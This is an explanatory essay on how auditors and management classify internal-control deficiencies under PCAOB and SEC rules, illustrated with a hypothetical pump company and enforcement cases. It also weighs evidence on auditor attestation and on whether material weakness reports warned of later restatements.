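When an auditor finds a control that does not work, she must decide how serious the problem is, and that decision determines who learns of it. If she classifies it as a material weakness, she must give an adverse opinion, and investors can read the reason. If she classifies it one step lower, as a significant deficiency, she can give a clean opinion, and the company does not have to disclose the problem to anyone outside.

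### The three grades

The definitions below come from the PCAOB's AS 2201. The SEC's rules for management define the two upper grades in the same way.

| Grade | Definition | Whom the auditor must tell in writing | Must the public learn of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control deficiency | The design or operation of a control does not let employees, in their normal work, prevent or detect misstatements in time | Management; she also informs the audit committee that she has done so | No |
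| Significant deficiency | One or more deficiencies, less severe than a material weakness but "important enough to merit attention" from those who oversee financial reporting | Management and the audit committee | No |
| Material weakness | One or more deficiencies that leave a "reasonable possibility" that the controls will neither prevent a material misstatement of the annual or interim statements nor detect it in time | Management and the audit committee | Yes, in management's report and in any auditor's opinion on ICFR |

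The definition of a material weakness includes the word "interim", so it covers quarterly reports as well as annual ones. A deficiency that would let an error in the March figures go undetected until December can therefore be a material weakness, even if the annual figures end up right.

Auditors do not have to search for significant deficiencies or ordinary control deficiencies, so their letters about them list only those they came across. Executives must also include significant deficiencies in their own disclosures under Section 302.

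### Likelihood and size

To identify a material weakness, the auditor considers whether it is reasonably possible that the controls will miss a misstatement, and how large that misstatement could be. The PCAOB takes its terms for likelihood from an accounting rule on uncertain losses, such as those from lawsuits. Under that rule, an event is remote if its chance is slight, reasonably possible if its chance is more than remote but less than likely, and probable if it is likely. The PCAOB counts an event as a "reasonable possibility" if it is either reasonably possible or probable, so a material weakness can exist even if a misstatement is less likely than not. The auditor does not have to express the likelihood as a percentage.

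A misstatement is more likely if the asset is easy to steal or if the amount depends on difficult judgments. Its possible size depends on the amounts and the number of transactions that pass through the weak control, now or in the near future.

At the pump company, where materiality is $2 million, an accountant is supposed to compare the list of what each customer owes with the total for receivables in the ledger every month. He has not done so since August. Clerks sometimes post a payment twice or to the wrong account, so an error is reasonably possible. From the volume of unreconciled transactions, the auditor estimates that as much as $3 million could be wrong without anyone noticing. Because that exceeds materiality, the missed reconciliation is a material weakness.

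Suppose she does the reconciliation herself and finds an error of only $40,000. The classification stays the same, because severity depends on what errors could get past the controls. Finding a small error is not evidence that large ones are impossible, though finding a $2.5 million error would have been strong evidence that material errors are possible.

### Compensating controls

Another control may catch the errors that a deficient control misses. Suppose the finance chief uses shipping and bank records each month to calculate the total customers should owe, and investigates if the ledger differs by more than $500,000. An error of $3 million would trigger an investigation. Because he checks the whole balance, smaller errors would also trigger one once they added up to more than $500,000. If he checked only the change during each month, he could miss a $400,000 error six months in a row,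 for a total of $2.4 million.

The PCAOB lets a compensating control reduce the severity of a deficiency only if the control is precise enough to prevent or detect a material misstatement. If the auditor tests the finance chief's review and finds that it works, the largest error that could remain is about $500,000, so the missed reconciliation is no longer a material weakness. It is still a deficiency, and the auditor would probably classify it as significant because the audit committee has good reason to want to know that nobody reconciled a $70 million account for four months.

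When the PCAOB was writing *Auditing Standard No. 2*, companies complained that they would have to fix flaws they had deliberately left alone because repairs cost too much. The board replied in the standard that companies usually make this decision because they have an effective compensating control, which can make the likelihood of a misstatement remote.

### Several deficiencies together

The auditor must also consider deficiencies in combination, particularly if they affect the same account, assertion or component of internal control. Suppose she finds a second problem in receivables. Nobody reviews the credit manager's estimate of how much customers will fail to pay, and that estimate could be $1.7 million too low. The finance chief's monthly review would not catch the error, because it checks what customers owe and not whether they will pay.

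| Deficiencies in receivables | Possible misstatement | Material weakness? |
|---|---|---|
| Missed reconciliation, no monthly review | $3.0 million | Yes |
| Missed reconciliation, effective monthly review | $0.5 million | No |
| Unreviewed estimate alone | $1.7 million | No |
| Missed reconciliation and unreviewed estimate, effective monthly review | $2.2 million | Yes, if a combined error above $2 million is reasonably possible |

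In the last case, the auditor has to judge whether the chance of a combined error above $2 million is more than slight. The total reaches $2.2 million only if both errors are near their maximum and both overstate receivables, and large errors are often less likely than small ones. But two deficiencies in one account make an error more likely.

A second deficiency can also disable the compensating control. If the accountant who skips the reconciliation can alter the spreadsheet that the finance chief uses for his review, the review may miss the error, and the possible misstatement is $3 million again.

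Companies sometimes evaluate each control deficiency only individually. According to Deloitte's *3.6 Internal Control Over Financial Reporting*, SEC staff have asked companies that acknowledged numerous deficiencies but reported no material weakness how they evaluated those deficiencies in the aggregate.

### Four indicators and the prudent official

The PCAOB lists four indicators of a material weakness:

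- senior managers have committed fraud, even if the amount was immaterial;
- the company has restated earlier financial statements to correct a material misstatement;
- the auditor has found a material misstatement in the current period that the company's controls apparently would have missed;
- the audit committee does not oversee financial reporting and ICFR effectively.

An indicator of material weakness does not by itself determine how a deficiency is classified. For example, a company may restate last year's accounts but repair the faulty control before this year ends. AS 2 was stricter. It had a longer list of "strong indicators", each of which counted as at least a significant deficiency, and the PCAOB wanted auditors to lean toward classifying them as material weaknesses.

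Commenters on that earlier list objected to most of the items that remain today. Some argued that a company that catches its own chief financial officer committing fraud has shown that its controls work. The PCAOB agreed that this might be true of fraud by ordinary employees, but it considered fraud by senior managers strong evidence of a poor control environment, no matter who discovers it.

Others expected disputes about who found a misstatement first, because companies often finish their accounts while the auditor is checking them. Several companies said they would make the auditor wait until they had finished. The PCAOB kept the indicator because some managers relied on the auditor to find their mistakes. It also thought that extra checking before handing over the figures might improve companies' controls.

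Companies had a more basic objection to the indicator about the audit committee, because they saw a conflict of interest in asking auditors to judge the committee that hires them. The PCAOB answered that society had always expected auditors to challenge the people who paid them. That is true, but the scandals before 2002 had given Congress little reason to trust auditors to do so.

Finally, the auditor applies the law's "prudent officials" test of reasonable assurance to the deficiency. If the deficiency might prevent such officials from concluding that they have reasonable assurance about the accounts, she must treat it as another indicator of a material weakness. At the pump company, she might calculate a possible misstatement of $1.8 million, which is $200,000 under the limit. If the cause is that nobody in the accounting department understands service contracts, that margin would hardly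 reassure a prudent official. The test can only make the classification more severe, because she cannot use it under the standard to excuse a deficiency that already meets the definition of a material weakness.

### From "more than remote" to "reasonable possibility"

Before 2004, the profession's standard defined a material weakness as a condition in which the controls did not reduce the risk of a material misstatement to "a relatively low level". The PCAOB thought auditors would apply the definition more consistently if it used a term they already knew, so AS 2 referred to a "more than remote" likelihood of a material misstatement. A significant deficiency required the same likelihood, but the possible misstatement only had to be "more than inconsequential". Most commenters objected to these definitions, mainly because they thought the threshold for significant deficiencies was too low.

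The 2007 change to "reasonable possibility" did not alter the threshold for a material weakness, because any likelihood above remote is either reasonably possible or probable. Cooley's *SEC posts final rule amendments regarding management's report on internal control* observes that the new phrase "certainly sounds less severe".

Any practical effect of the new wording must therefore have come from correcting auditors who had misread the old phrase and classified too many deficiencies as material weaknesses. The effect after 2007 is hard to measure because adverse opinions were already becoming less common under the old wording. According to Glass Lewis' *Materially Weak* (2007), the share of companies receiving them fell from 16 percent in the first year of control audits to 11 percent in the second. Any later decline could be a continuation of that trend.

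The definition of a significant deficiency changed much more. The PCAOB first proposed to keep a test of likelihood and size, replacing "more than inconsequential" with "significant". The final definition doesn't test for likelihood or size. The SEC's *Definition of the Term Significant Deficiency* (2007) explained that a likelihood test might discourage judgment and lead managers and auditors to search for problems less severe than material weaknesses.

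### What companies disclose

Ge and McVay (2005), in *The Disclosure of Material Weaknesses in Internal Control after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act*, counted 493 separate deficiencies in the material weaknesses that 261 companies disclosed between August 2002 and November 2004. The largest group, 119, concerned particular accounts, most often inventory, accounts receivable and accounts payable. Another 82 came from a lack of trained staff, 68 from the period-end process or accounting policies, and 55 from revenue recognition. Poor segregation of duties and missed reconciliations accounted for 45 each, and only 14 deficiencies concerned technology.

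The companies were smaller and less profitable than others, with a median book value of $40 million compared with $101 million. Ge and McVay conclude that most of the weaknesses arose because companies devoted too few resources to accounting. But the smallest fifth of the companies had only 2 percent of the weaknesses in recording revenue, while the largest fifth had 27 percent, the most of any group. Larger companies may face more pressure to meet profit targets and may therefore leave themselves some discretion in their rules for recording revenue.

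Companies made these disclosures before the first control audits, so they show only the problems companies admitted. After accounting for size, complexity and profitability, Ge and McVay found that clients of large audit firms were more likely to report a weakness. It seems unlikely that these clients had worse controls. Large audit firms have more to lose in court, so they may have looked harder for problems.

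Whether a problem affects one account or the whole company changes what an auditor can do about it. If inventory records are unreliable, she can count more of the inventory herself. If the accountants are incompetent or the chief executive cares only about his targets, she does not know which figures to check. Doyle, Ge and McVay (2007), in *Determinants of weaknesses in internal control over financial reporting*, studied 779 companies and found that those with company-wide problems tended to be smaller, younger and financially weaker. Companies with weaknesses in particular accounts were generally healthy but had complicated or fast-changing businesses.

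Company-wide weaknesses are also associated with less reliable figures. Accruals are amounts a company records before the cash moves, such as the pump maker's receivables. *Accruals quality and internal control over financial reporting* (Doyle, Ge and McVay, 2007) examined 705 companies with material weaknesses and found that their accruals were generally poor predictors of later cash flows. Company-wide weaknesses drove this result, and weaknesses in particular accounts showed no such relation. This is consistent with the idea that auditors can work around a narrow problem but not a broad one. However, small and struggling companies may also find it harder to predict their cash flows, whatever their controls.

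A company's own description can make a broad problem look narrow. Symbol Technologies shipped more products than its customers needed in order to meet its quarterly sales targets. It disclosed a material weakness in how it processed revenue, saying the process required "substantial manual intervention". The SEC, however, described a "numbers driven" company obsessed with meeting financial projections. An investor who read only the disclosure might have expected new software to solve the problem.

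### Why companies and auditors grade down

A small change in the auditor's or management's estimate of a problem's severity can determine whether it is reported in a private letter or publicly disclosed as a material weakness. Managers want to avoid public disclosure. According to *Where Material Weaknesses Really Matter* (2004), it often leads to short-term swings in the share price, attracts regulators and invites shareholder lawsuits. The auditor also knows that the client will be unhappy with the more severe classification.

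The temptation to understate a deficiency's severity existed even when its classification was private. While writing AS 2, the PCAOB noted that auditors had historically reported few material weaknesses to management and audit committees. This was largely to be expected, since nobody had required auditors to search for them. But the board was also concerned about cases in which auditors had seen a material weakness and had not reported it as one.

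The case of Magnum Hunter Resources, an oil and gas company, shows how the less severe classification can prevail. Its revenue grew from $6 million in 2009 to more than $100 million in 2011, largely through acquisitions, and its accounting department could not keep up. In November 2011, the department stopped completing its standard monthly close. The SEC's *In the Matter of Ronald D. Ormand* (2016) describes what followed. Ormand, the former finance chief, neither admitted nor denied the findings.

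In early 2012 a consultant warned of a "substantial risk" of error because of inadequate staffing, but classified the problem as a significant deficiency without explaining why. The audit partner wrote that the company did not have adequate internal control over financial reporting, and then chose the same classification. He reasoned that his audit had found no material errors, that the company had hired more accountants, and that the existing ones were overworked but competent. Ormand and the chief accounting officer also relied on the absence of a material error. The company told investors that its controls were effective.

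The SEC rejected the argument that the absence of an actual error made the deficiency less severe, because severity depends on what could happen. The company also had few safeguards if the staff made a mistake. The chief accounting officer, the most senior person with an accounting background, had signed off on one quarterly report five days after the company filed it.

The penalties were modest. The law firm Freeman Mathis & Gary reports that the company agreed to pay $250,000, subject to bankruptcy court approval, and that the two officers paid $25,000 and $15,000. Penalties this small may not outweigh the expected harm from disclosing a material weakness, especially if the SEC rarely brings a case over the classification alone. But an enforcement action also damages the careers of the people it names, which probably worries a finance chief more than a $25,000 penalty.

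### Rules or judgment

Giving managers and auditors less discretion would be one way to resist the temptation. In 2007, the New York State Society of Certified Public Accountants and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's capital markets center commented on the SEC's definition and wanted more precise guidance, including numerical thresholds. They argued that it would help management and auditors agree and would avoid unnecessary costs.

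The SEC declined and left the decision to the people who know the company's circumstances. Many commenters accepted that different companies would then report different things to their audit committees, partly because significant deficiencies stay private. This argument is weaker for material weaknesses, because investors compare companies' public reports.

Even so, a numerical rule seems unlikely to work there, because nobody can measure whether the pump company's receivables have an 8 or a 12 percent chance of being wrong by $2 million. If the limit were 10 percent, a manager who wanted the less severe classification would only have to argue for 8. A rule based on size alone would be easier to check, but it would ignore the deficiencies that matter most, such as a dishonest chief executive, because they have no dollar amount.

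Under the profession's old standard, a deficiency was reportable if the auditor judged that it was. In 2004, the PCAOB objected that nobody could question that decision, and it wanted auditors to be accountable for their judgments.

Written reasons are one way to provide that accountability. In the Magnum Hunter case, the SEC objected to both the grade and the lack of an explanation for it. *SEC Enforcement of Internal Control Over Financial Reporting*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, notes that management had not documented its basis for grading the staffing problem. A regulator can review such reasons without a numerical threshold, but investors cannot, because a company that chooses the lower grade does not have to disclose the problem to them.

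## Management's self-assessment compared with the auditor's attestation

Management decides how serious a control failure is before the outside auditor does. Most US public companies are exempt from the auditor's attestation, so the only published assessment of their controls is the one Section 404(a) requires from management. Investors in those companies have to rely on that assessment and on how thoroughly management looked for problems.

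### How management makes its assessment

The SEC's *Commission Guidance Regarding Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2007) describes one way for management to assess internal control. Companies can choose another method, but a company that follows the guidance has met its duty to evaluate its controls. The evaluation is meant to give management a reasonable basis for saying whether any material weakness exists at year-end.

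Management begins by considering how accounting rules apply to its business and what could make a figure materially wrong, including fraud and override of controls by senior managers. At the pump manufacturer, the finance chief already knows that the service contracts are difficult to account for and that the company has only one bank loan, whereas an auditor would have to find this out.

Next, management identifies controls that address those risks. It does not have to list every control in a process, and if two cover the same risk, it may choose the one that is easier to evaluate. Suppose the finance chief multiplies the loan balance by the interest rate at year-end and compares the result with recorded interest expense. If this check is precise enough, management can ignore every other control over interest. It has to document only the controls it relies on.

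Management then gathers evidence that the controls work, and gathers more where the risk is higher. The risk depends on how easily the figure could be materially wrong and how easily the control could fail. The evidence can come from direct tests, usually by people who do not run the control, or from ongoing monitoring, which includes self-assessment by the people who do. For routine payroll, the payroll supervisor's review might be enough. For the warranty estimate, which depends on judgment and which the finance chief could manipulate, management would ordinarily need tests or monitoring by someone more objective, such as an internal auditor.

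In a small company, management's daily contact with the controls can replace separate tests. An owner who supervises two bookkeepers and opens the bank statements herself may know enough to judge whether the bank reconciliation works. Her documentation can consist of emails and short memos. The chief executive of a company with several layers of management ordinarily can't rely on such knowledge because he does not see the work.

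Finally, management classifies the deficiencies using the auditor's definition of a material weakness and writes its report. Management must state whether ICFR is effective and may not write that it is "effective except for" a problem. The SEC also encourages companies to explain what caused a weakness, how it could affect the accounts and what they are doing about it.

Management has no equivalent of the auditor's disclaimer. If an outside payroll firm refuses to provide evidence about its controls, the auditor can decline to give an opinion, but management still has to decide whether the gap is serious enough to call ICFR ineffective.

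In other respects management has much more freedom than the auditor. It may decide that a low-risk control needs no direct testing, while the auditor can never rely on inquiry alone to conclude that a control works. Some commenters on the draft guidance asked the SEC for sample sizes and testing methods, but the agency refused because it feared that detailed examples would become a single method for every company. Investor advocates warned that some companies would use the flexibility to perform inadequate evaluations. The SEC replied that concentrating on the highest risks would make evaluations better.

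Readers of the reports cannot easily tell whether management or the auditor was right in a particular case. Management must name the framework it used but does not have to describe its tests. One company may report effective controls after its internal auditors re-performed hundreds of approvals, and another after its department heads filled in a questionnaire about their own work.

### The quarterly certificates

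Executives began signing Section 302 certificates in 2002, two years before the first control audits. The statute requires them to evaluate the controls within the 90 days before each report. Under the SEC's rules, the evaluation covers "disclosure controls and procedures", which apply to the accounts and everything else the company must report, such as lawsuits.

| | Section 302 certificate | Section 404(a) assessment | Section 404(b) attestation |
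|---|---|---|---|
| Who concludes | Chief executive and chief financial officer, personally | Management | Outside auditor |
| How often | Every quarter | Every year | Every year, unless the company is exempt |
| Basis | The officers' knowledge and their own evaluation | Evidence scaled to risk, judged against a recognized framework | The auditor's own tests, judged against the same framework |
| Who learns of a significant deficiency | Auditor and audit committee | No public disclosure required | Management and audit committee |

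The certificates give the two people who sign them a strong personal reason to ask questions, but much of what they certify is limited to what they know. If nobody tells the pump maker's chief executive that the receivables reconciliation stopped in August, he can honestly sign in October. The early certificates seem to have missed many deficiencies, since the number reported rose sharply as the first control audits approached. The annual assessment is supposed to fix this by requiring management to collect evidence on the controls that matter.

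### What the auditor adds to management's report

Comparing management's conclusion with the auditor's doesn't show how much the auditor contributed. The SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026), which proposes exempting more companies from attestation, reports that where an attestation is required, management and auditors report ineffective controls at nearly identical rates. Each side tells the other what it has found before either publishes. If the auditor discovers a missing reconciliation in November, management's report in February will include it, and a reader cannot tell who found it.

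Changes after auditors began testing provide better evidence. SEC staff reviewed the research in 2011 and concluded that auditor testing at companies subject to attestation had generally led to the disclosure of deficiencies that management had not previously disclosed. They also concluded that attestation appeared to make control reports more informative and improve financial reporting. Auditor testing is useful whether management overlooked these deficiencies or knew of them and judged them too minor to report.

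Most of this research dates from the early years of control audits, and the auditor's attestation may add less today. Standards now require auditors to consider a company's controls when they assess risk, even in an audit of the financial statements alone. An exempt company's auditor may therefore notice the missing reconciliation too, although she has no duty to test controls for an opinion on ICFR.

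What management reports differs greatly between companies with and without an auditor's attestation. The SEC classifies companies mainly by the value of their publicly held shares. Non-accelerated filers, the smallest group, are exempt from attestation. Most accelerated filers, the middle group, need one, as do all large accelerated filers, which have at least $700 million of such shares.

| Filer type | Management reports ineffective ICFR (average of recent years) | Ineffective four years in a row, to 2024 | Share of those ineffective in 2024 that had been so for four years |
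|---|---|---|---|
| Non-accelerated | About 42% | About 25% | More than two-thirds |
| Accelerated | About 16% | About 4% | About 30% |
| Large accelerated | About 5% | About 0.4% | About 11% |

The first column shows that more than two in five managers admit a material weakness even when no auditor gives an opinion on their controls. These admissions do not show how many other weaknesses management missed or classified as less severe.

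The table also understates the problems at companies with attestation, because it leaves out weaknesses that the auditor found and the company fixed before year-end. These early fixes may explain some of the low rate among large companies.

The persistence of weaknesses is more troubling. Most exempt companies that reported ineffective controls in 2024 had been reporting them for years, so public disclosure alone evidently did not make them fix the problem. A small firm may be unable to afford another accountant, and an auditor's attestation would not change that. But some of these companies may find it cheaper to repeat the same disclosure every year than to fix the problem. Schneider Downs, an accounting firm, reports that opponents of the 2026 proposal, citing research by Ge, Koester and McVay, argued that without attestation, companies may have less incentive to fix deficiencies promptly.

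Cunningham argues against control audits, concluding that the history of these reports does not support the theory that such audits improve financial reporting. The share of all companies whose management reported ineffective ICFR rose from 16.5 percent in 2007 to 23.9 percent in 2014 and has since stayed in the low twenties. But the rate rose much more at companies exempt from control audits, from 27.4 to 42.4 percent. The trend may reflect worse controls or more candid managers, and it is weak evidence of what auditors achieve.

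### Restatements with and without attestation

Restatements measure the result more directly because they correct published figures that were wrong. GAO reproduces the SEC's rates of material restatements for 2014 to 2016, grouped by the year of the faulty accounts. Emerging growth companies, mostly young companies that recently went public, are exempt from attestation and have their own row.

| Filer type | Attestation required? | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | Average |
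|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-accelerated | No | 3.3% | 2.6% | 1.7% | 2.5% |
| Accelerated | Yes | 2.9% | 3.1% | 2.1% | 2.7% |
| Large accelerated | Yes | 2.1% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Emerging growth | No | 4.9% | 4.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |

The exempt non-accelerated filers restated slightly less often than the accelerated filers, which had to have attestation. Someone could cite only this comparison to argue for abolishing attestation, or compare emerging growth companies with large accelerated filers to argue for extending it.

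Neither comparison isolates the effect of attestation. The two exempt groups differ by 1.5 percentage points and the two attested groups by 1.2, so something other than attestation must account for those gaps. The non-accelerated and accelerated filers differ by only 0.2 points.

A company's age may matter, because one that went public two years ago may still be building its accounting department. Size may matter too, because a large company can afford specialists. The type of business also matters. Many non-accelerated filers have little or no revenue, and research cited by the SEC has found that such companies make fewer material restatements. A biotechnology firm without a product has no sales to record in the wrong year, so it may have few restatements despite poor controls that would cause trouble if it had sales.

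A company also restates its accounts only if someone finds the error. If auditors examine attested companies more closely, they may find errors that would go unnoticed at other companies. Attestation could then reduce the number of errors while leaving the number of restatements unchanged.

Other counts look worse for exempt companies. GAO reports that non-accelerated filers, which are 49 percent of filers, made 77 percent of all restatements in 2021 and 62 percent in 2023. If their share of filers was the same in 2023, an exempt company was about 1.7 times as likely to restate that year as a non-exempt one. The 2021 figure is a poor guide because shell companies set up to buy other businesses accounted for 60 percent of those restatements. These counts also include less serious restatements and do not separate the young companies from the rest. The SEC's more recent figures for material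 restatements show only a slightly higher rate at non-accelerated filers than at accelerated filers.

GAO also drew a random sample of 100 restatements from 2022 and 2023. Of the 56 exempt companies, 41 (73 percent) cited both ineffective ICFR and material weaknesses, compared with 26 of the 44 others (59 percent). A gap of that size could easily arise by chance in such a small sample. The sample also cannot show whether attestation prevents errors, because all of these companies had already found an error in their accounts.

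### Comparisons that try to remove the differences

One remedy is to compare companies just above a size threshold with companies just below it, since they should otherwise be much alike. Cunningham cites such a study, which found that companies subject to Section 404 had lower discretionary accruals, the part of accruals that managers can most easily manipulate. As he describes it, the study compared these companies with exempt ones, so part of the difference may be due to management's assessment rather than the auditor.

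Companies can also choose which side of a threshold they are on. Cunningham notes that some raise dividends, buy back shares or borrow instead of issuing stock to stay below it. If the companies that do this have more to hide, those just below the threshold will look worse even if attestation has no effect. If they are well-run companies avoiding a fee, those just below it will look better.

Companies that volunteer for attestation are no better as a comparison group, because a company that expects a bad opinion is unlikely to pay for one. The SEC estimates that less than 6 percent of exempt companies volunteered in 2024, which suggests that most managers think attestation costs their company more than it is worth. But managers don't count every benefit, because if attestation makes investors trust the whole market, the company that pays for it gets only a small part of the gain.

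The SEC provided a better test in 2020, when it exempted companies from auditor attestation if they had less than $100 million in annual revenue and met its definition of a smaller reporting company. Commissioner Allison Herren Lee dissented, writing in *Statement on the Rollback of Auditor Attestation Requirements* that there was "no question" that removing attestation increased the risk of ineffective controls and unreliable financial statements.

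A recent study described in the SEC's 2026 proposal compared newly exempt companies with companies that still needed auditor attestation. Although many of the exempt companies stopped buying attestation, the study found no significant difference between the groups in the material weaknesses management reported or in the quality of financial reporting.

This is the best recent evidence that self-assessment can be enough, and it counts against Lee's prediction, at least for the first years. But the number of reported weaknesses could have stayed the same because controls didn't change and management remained equally honest, or because controls got worse while management found or admitted a smaller share of the problems. The finding on reporting quality makes the second explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

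The newly exempt companies had also been through control audits until then, so they still had the documentation, trained staff and habits from those years. For this reason, the SEC expects any effect of its new proposal to be gradual.

### Whether self-assessment is enough

One argument for relying on management's assessment is that other checks remain without the auditor's attestation. Officers still certify the accounts and the controls under threat of criminal penalties, the audit committee still oversees them, and the outside auditor still tests the figures. An auditor who finds a material weakness must report it in writing to management and the committee. Management also knows the business better than the auditor does and can use the saved fee to hire another accountant. Cunningham would give officer certifications and board oversight more weight in regulation than audits of controls.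 He thinks certifications do more to improve reporting because officers, rather than auditors, are usually the wrongdoers.

If officers are usually the wrongdoers, their assessment of their own controls is weakest where investors need it most. If the pump company's finance chief made the $3 million journal entry, he would also oversee the evaluation of controls over journal entries, and he could decide that monitoring by his own staff was sufficient evidence. The threat of prison might restrain him, but his certificate would not give anyone else a reason to investigate.

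Honest managers also need a check, because people who design a control tend to think it works. The 2007 guidance lets managers choose which controls to evaluate and how much evidence is enough. An auditor tends to overlook different things than managers do, and she has to defend her work to inspectors. Even when she finds nothing, employees may be less likely to skip reconciliations because they expect her to test them.

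People who have worked with attestation mostly think well of it. Corporate insiders surveyed in 2008 and 2009 considered its benefits greater than its costs, especially as they gained experience. In a more recent but very small survey, described by GAO, 14 biotechnology executives thought attestation improved controls and the reliability of the accounts, with smaller effects on detecting fraud and raising capital. Such answers are better evidence about controls, which executives see every day, than about whether attestation prevented fraud.

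An auditor can attest without challenging management, and the attestation then adds little to management's own assessment. At Magnum Hunter, the audit partner knew the accounting department was understaffed but accepted the less severe classification for much the same reasons as the company's officers.

The argument has become more urgent because the SEC's 2026 proposal would exempt 1,596 more companies from attestation, about 60 percent of those that now need it. These companies are generally larger and more established than those already exempt, and many have more analysts and institutional investors watching them. The SEC argues that auditors are less likely to find weak controls at these companies, and that outside scrutiny could partly replace the attestation. Such scrutiny is a plausible check on a company's strategy and profit margins, but a less plausible one on a missed reconciliation,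 which an analyst cannot see.

In September 2026, while the proposal was still pending, the Center for Audit Quality wrote in *ICFR's Role in the Public Company Accountability Framework* (2026) that the exemptions may be too broad. The center represents firms that earn fees from attestation, so its position is unsurprising, but it raises a point that the older research cannot settle. Companies increasingly use AI in financial reporting, and weaknesses in technology controls, which were rare in the disclosures of 2002 to 2004, are now common. Daily contact with a bookkeeper may show a manager whether a reconciliation works, but it shows her much less about an AI model that processes every invoice.

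The evidence from 2020 does not transfer easily to these companies either, because it concerns businesses with less than $100 million in revenue. The pump maker has $500 million in revenue, a warehouse full of inventory and a subsidiary that sells through agents. If its publicly held shares were worth $900 million, it would need an attestation today but might not under the proposal. Its accounts could go wrong in many more ways than those of a laboratory with no sales, and no study has yet followed companies like it for several years after their auditors stopped testing the controls.

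## Whether material weakness reports warned of later restatements

A material weakness report is most useful to investors if it reaches them before the company admits that its accounts were wrong. Researchers can check how often this happens because each restatement identifies published figures that contained an error, and the control report issued with those figures is public.

Some researchers start with companies that restated their accounts and count how many had reported a material weakness beforehand. Others start with companies that reported a weakness and count how many later restated. Their findings can seem to conflict because a reported weakness can be a useful warning even if most companies that restate had not reported one.

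### How many wrong accounts came with a warning

Rice and Weber (2011), in *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, studied companies that restated and that had control weaknesses at the time of the misstatement. Only 32.4 percent of them had reported a material weakness in the control reports that accompanied the original, wrong figures. The rest had told investors that their controls were effective, and their auditors had agreed. The share that reported a weakness fell over time.

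The share of restating companies that had reported material weaknesses beforehand depends on which companies one counts. In *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?*, Rice, Weber and Wu (2015) studied 659 companies that restated between November 2004 and 2010. According to *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404*, an American Accounting Association press release on the study, 134 of them (20 percent) had reported material weaknesses beforehand. Another 314 acknowledged weaknesses when they restated. Of the 448 companies that admitted a weakness at some point, 30 percent did so before restating. The remaining 211 never explicitly admitted one. Some of them may have had good controls that missed an error, since good controls provide reasonable, not absolute, assurance.

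In a smaller study over a longer period, *The effectiveness of the auditor's opinion on the internal controls*, Radu and Segalin Zanella (2022) compared 53 companies that restated at some point between 2005 and 2018 with 53 that had clean statements. Only 34 percent of the restating companies had received an adverse ICFR opinion while their accounts were wrong or in the year before. The other 66 percent had received a favorable opinion, which, according to GAO, changed after the problem became public. GAO also puts the gap between the two groups at 28.3 percentage points, which implies that about 6 percent of the companies with clean statements had an adverse opinion. Auditors therefore gave adverse opinions to roughly 18 restating companies and 3 with clean statements, a ratio of about six to one.

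The share is similar for fraud. *Internal Control Weaknesses and Financial Reporting Fraud* (Donelson, Ege and McInnis, 2015 working paper, published in a journal in 2017) covers 127 fraud cases that came to light between 2005 and 2010. In 36 of them (28 percent), the auditor had reported a material weakness before the fraud became known. More than 90 percent of the cases named the chief executive or the finance chief as a participant. Top managers can override controls that otherwise work, so a low share is not surprising. A manager committing fraud also has a strong reason to fix any visible weakness before year-end, to avoid closer scrutiny of the accounts.

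All of these studies leave out the most effective warnings, those that led a company to fix a weakness before it caused a misstatement. If the pump company reports in February that nobody reconciles its receivables, then hires an accountant and never publishes a wrong figure, it will not appear in any sample of restating companies. Rice and Weber acknowledge that their results may not apply to companies whose weaknesses did not lead to a restatement.

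### Warnings that came after the fact

By contrast, management cited ineffective ICFR in 93 of the 100 restatements from 2022 and 2023 that GAO sampled. But GAO took this information from the notices announcing the restatements, when management already knew about the error. Restating accounts to correct a material error is itself one of the four indicators of a material weakness, so management would have had difficulty calling the controls effective. GAO also cites a finding that 97 percent of the control reports issued within a year of a material restatement's announcement disclosed at least one material weakness.

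The split between exempt and nonexempt companies in this sample has the same limitation. It also counts only the 67 companies that cited both ineffective ICFR and material weaknesses, so it does not show how the 93 divide between the two groups.

Macy's, which Cunningham lists among the prominent companies that restated in 2024, had reported that its controls were effective and later reversed that conclusion. In late 2024 the department store chain announced that an employee had hidden delivery expenses, which it put at about $151 million over nearly three years. It concluded only then that its controls had been ineffective. A reader of the filings today will find both the hidden expenses and the admission of weak controls, but investors who read the reports as they came out had no warning.

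Hidden expenses are hard to catch because a sample of recorded bills cannot include one that a clerk left out. To find such a bill at the pump company, the auditor would have to start with the freight carrier's statements.

### What a warning is worth

An investor reading a new control report needs to know how likely the accounts are to be misstated, given the report's findings. The share of restating companies that had earlier reported weaknesses is not enough to work this out. She also needs to know how common misstatements are and how often companies with correct accounts report weaknesses.

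Suppose that in a set of 10,000 company-years, each covering one company for one year, the accounts are materially wrong in 3 percent, or 300. The rate is realistic, since the PCAOB's *Data Points* (2025) puts material restatements at around 3 percent a year from 2005 to 2024. Suppose also that auditors flag 34 percent of the wrong accounts and 5 percent of the rest, close to what Radu and Segalin Zanella found.

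| Control report | Accounts proved wrong | Accounts not proved wrong | Total | Share proved wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material weakness | 102 | 485 | 587 | 17.4% |
| Effective controls | 198 | 9,215 | 9,413 | 2.1% |
| All | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 | 3.0% |

A flagged company is about eight times as likely to have misstated accounts as an unflagged one, so investors have good reason to heed the flag. But auditors did not flag 198 of the 300 companies with misstated accounts. A clean report is only mildly reassuring, because the chance of a misstatement is still about 2 percent, compared with 3 percent for all companies.

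The 485 flags that were not followed by a known misstatement may still have been correct, because a material weakness can exist without any misstatement. Some of the accounts may also contain errors that no one has noticed.

The example also shows how misleading a sample can be if researchers draw half of it from companies that restated. In the sample of 106 companies, about 18 of the 21 with adverse opinions, or 86 percent, had restated. If the same auditors issued adverse opinions at nearly the same rate in a market where only 3 percent of accounts are wrong, about 17 percent of those opinions would be right.

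Counting reports issued after the fact also makes the reports seem more informative than they were. If the investor used GAO's 93 percent instead of 34 percent, 279 of the 300 wrong accounts would count as flagged. The share of flagged accounts that proved wrong would rise to about 37 percent, and the reports would look more than twice as informative as they were.

A restatement can prompt a material weakness report, but studies that guard against this problem still find the reports informative. Donelson and colleagues cite work by Feng and Li, who removed the cases in which a restatement had probably prompted the report and found that companies with material weaknesses still restated more than twice as often as the others.

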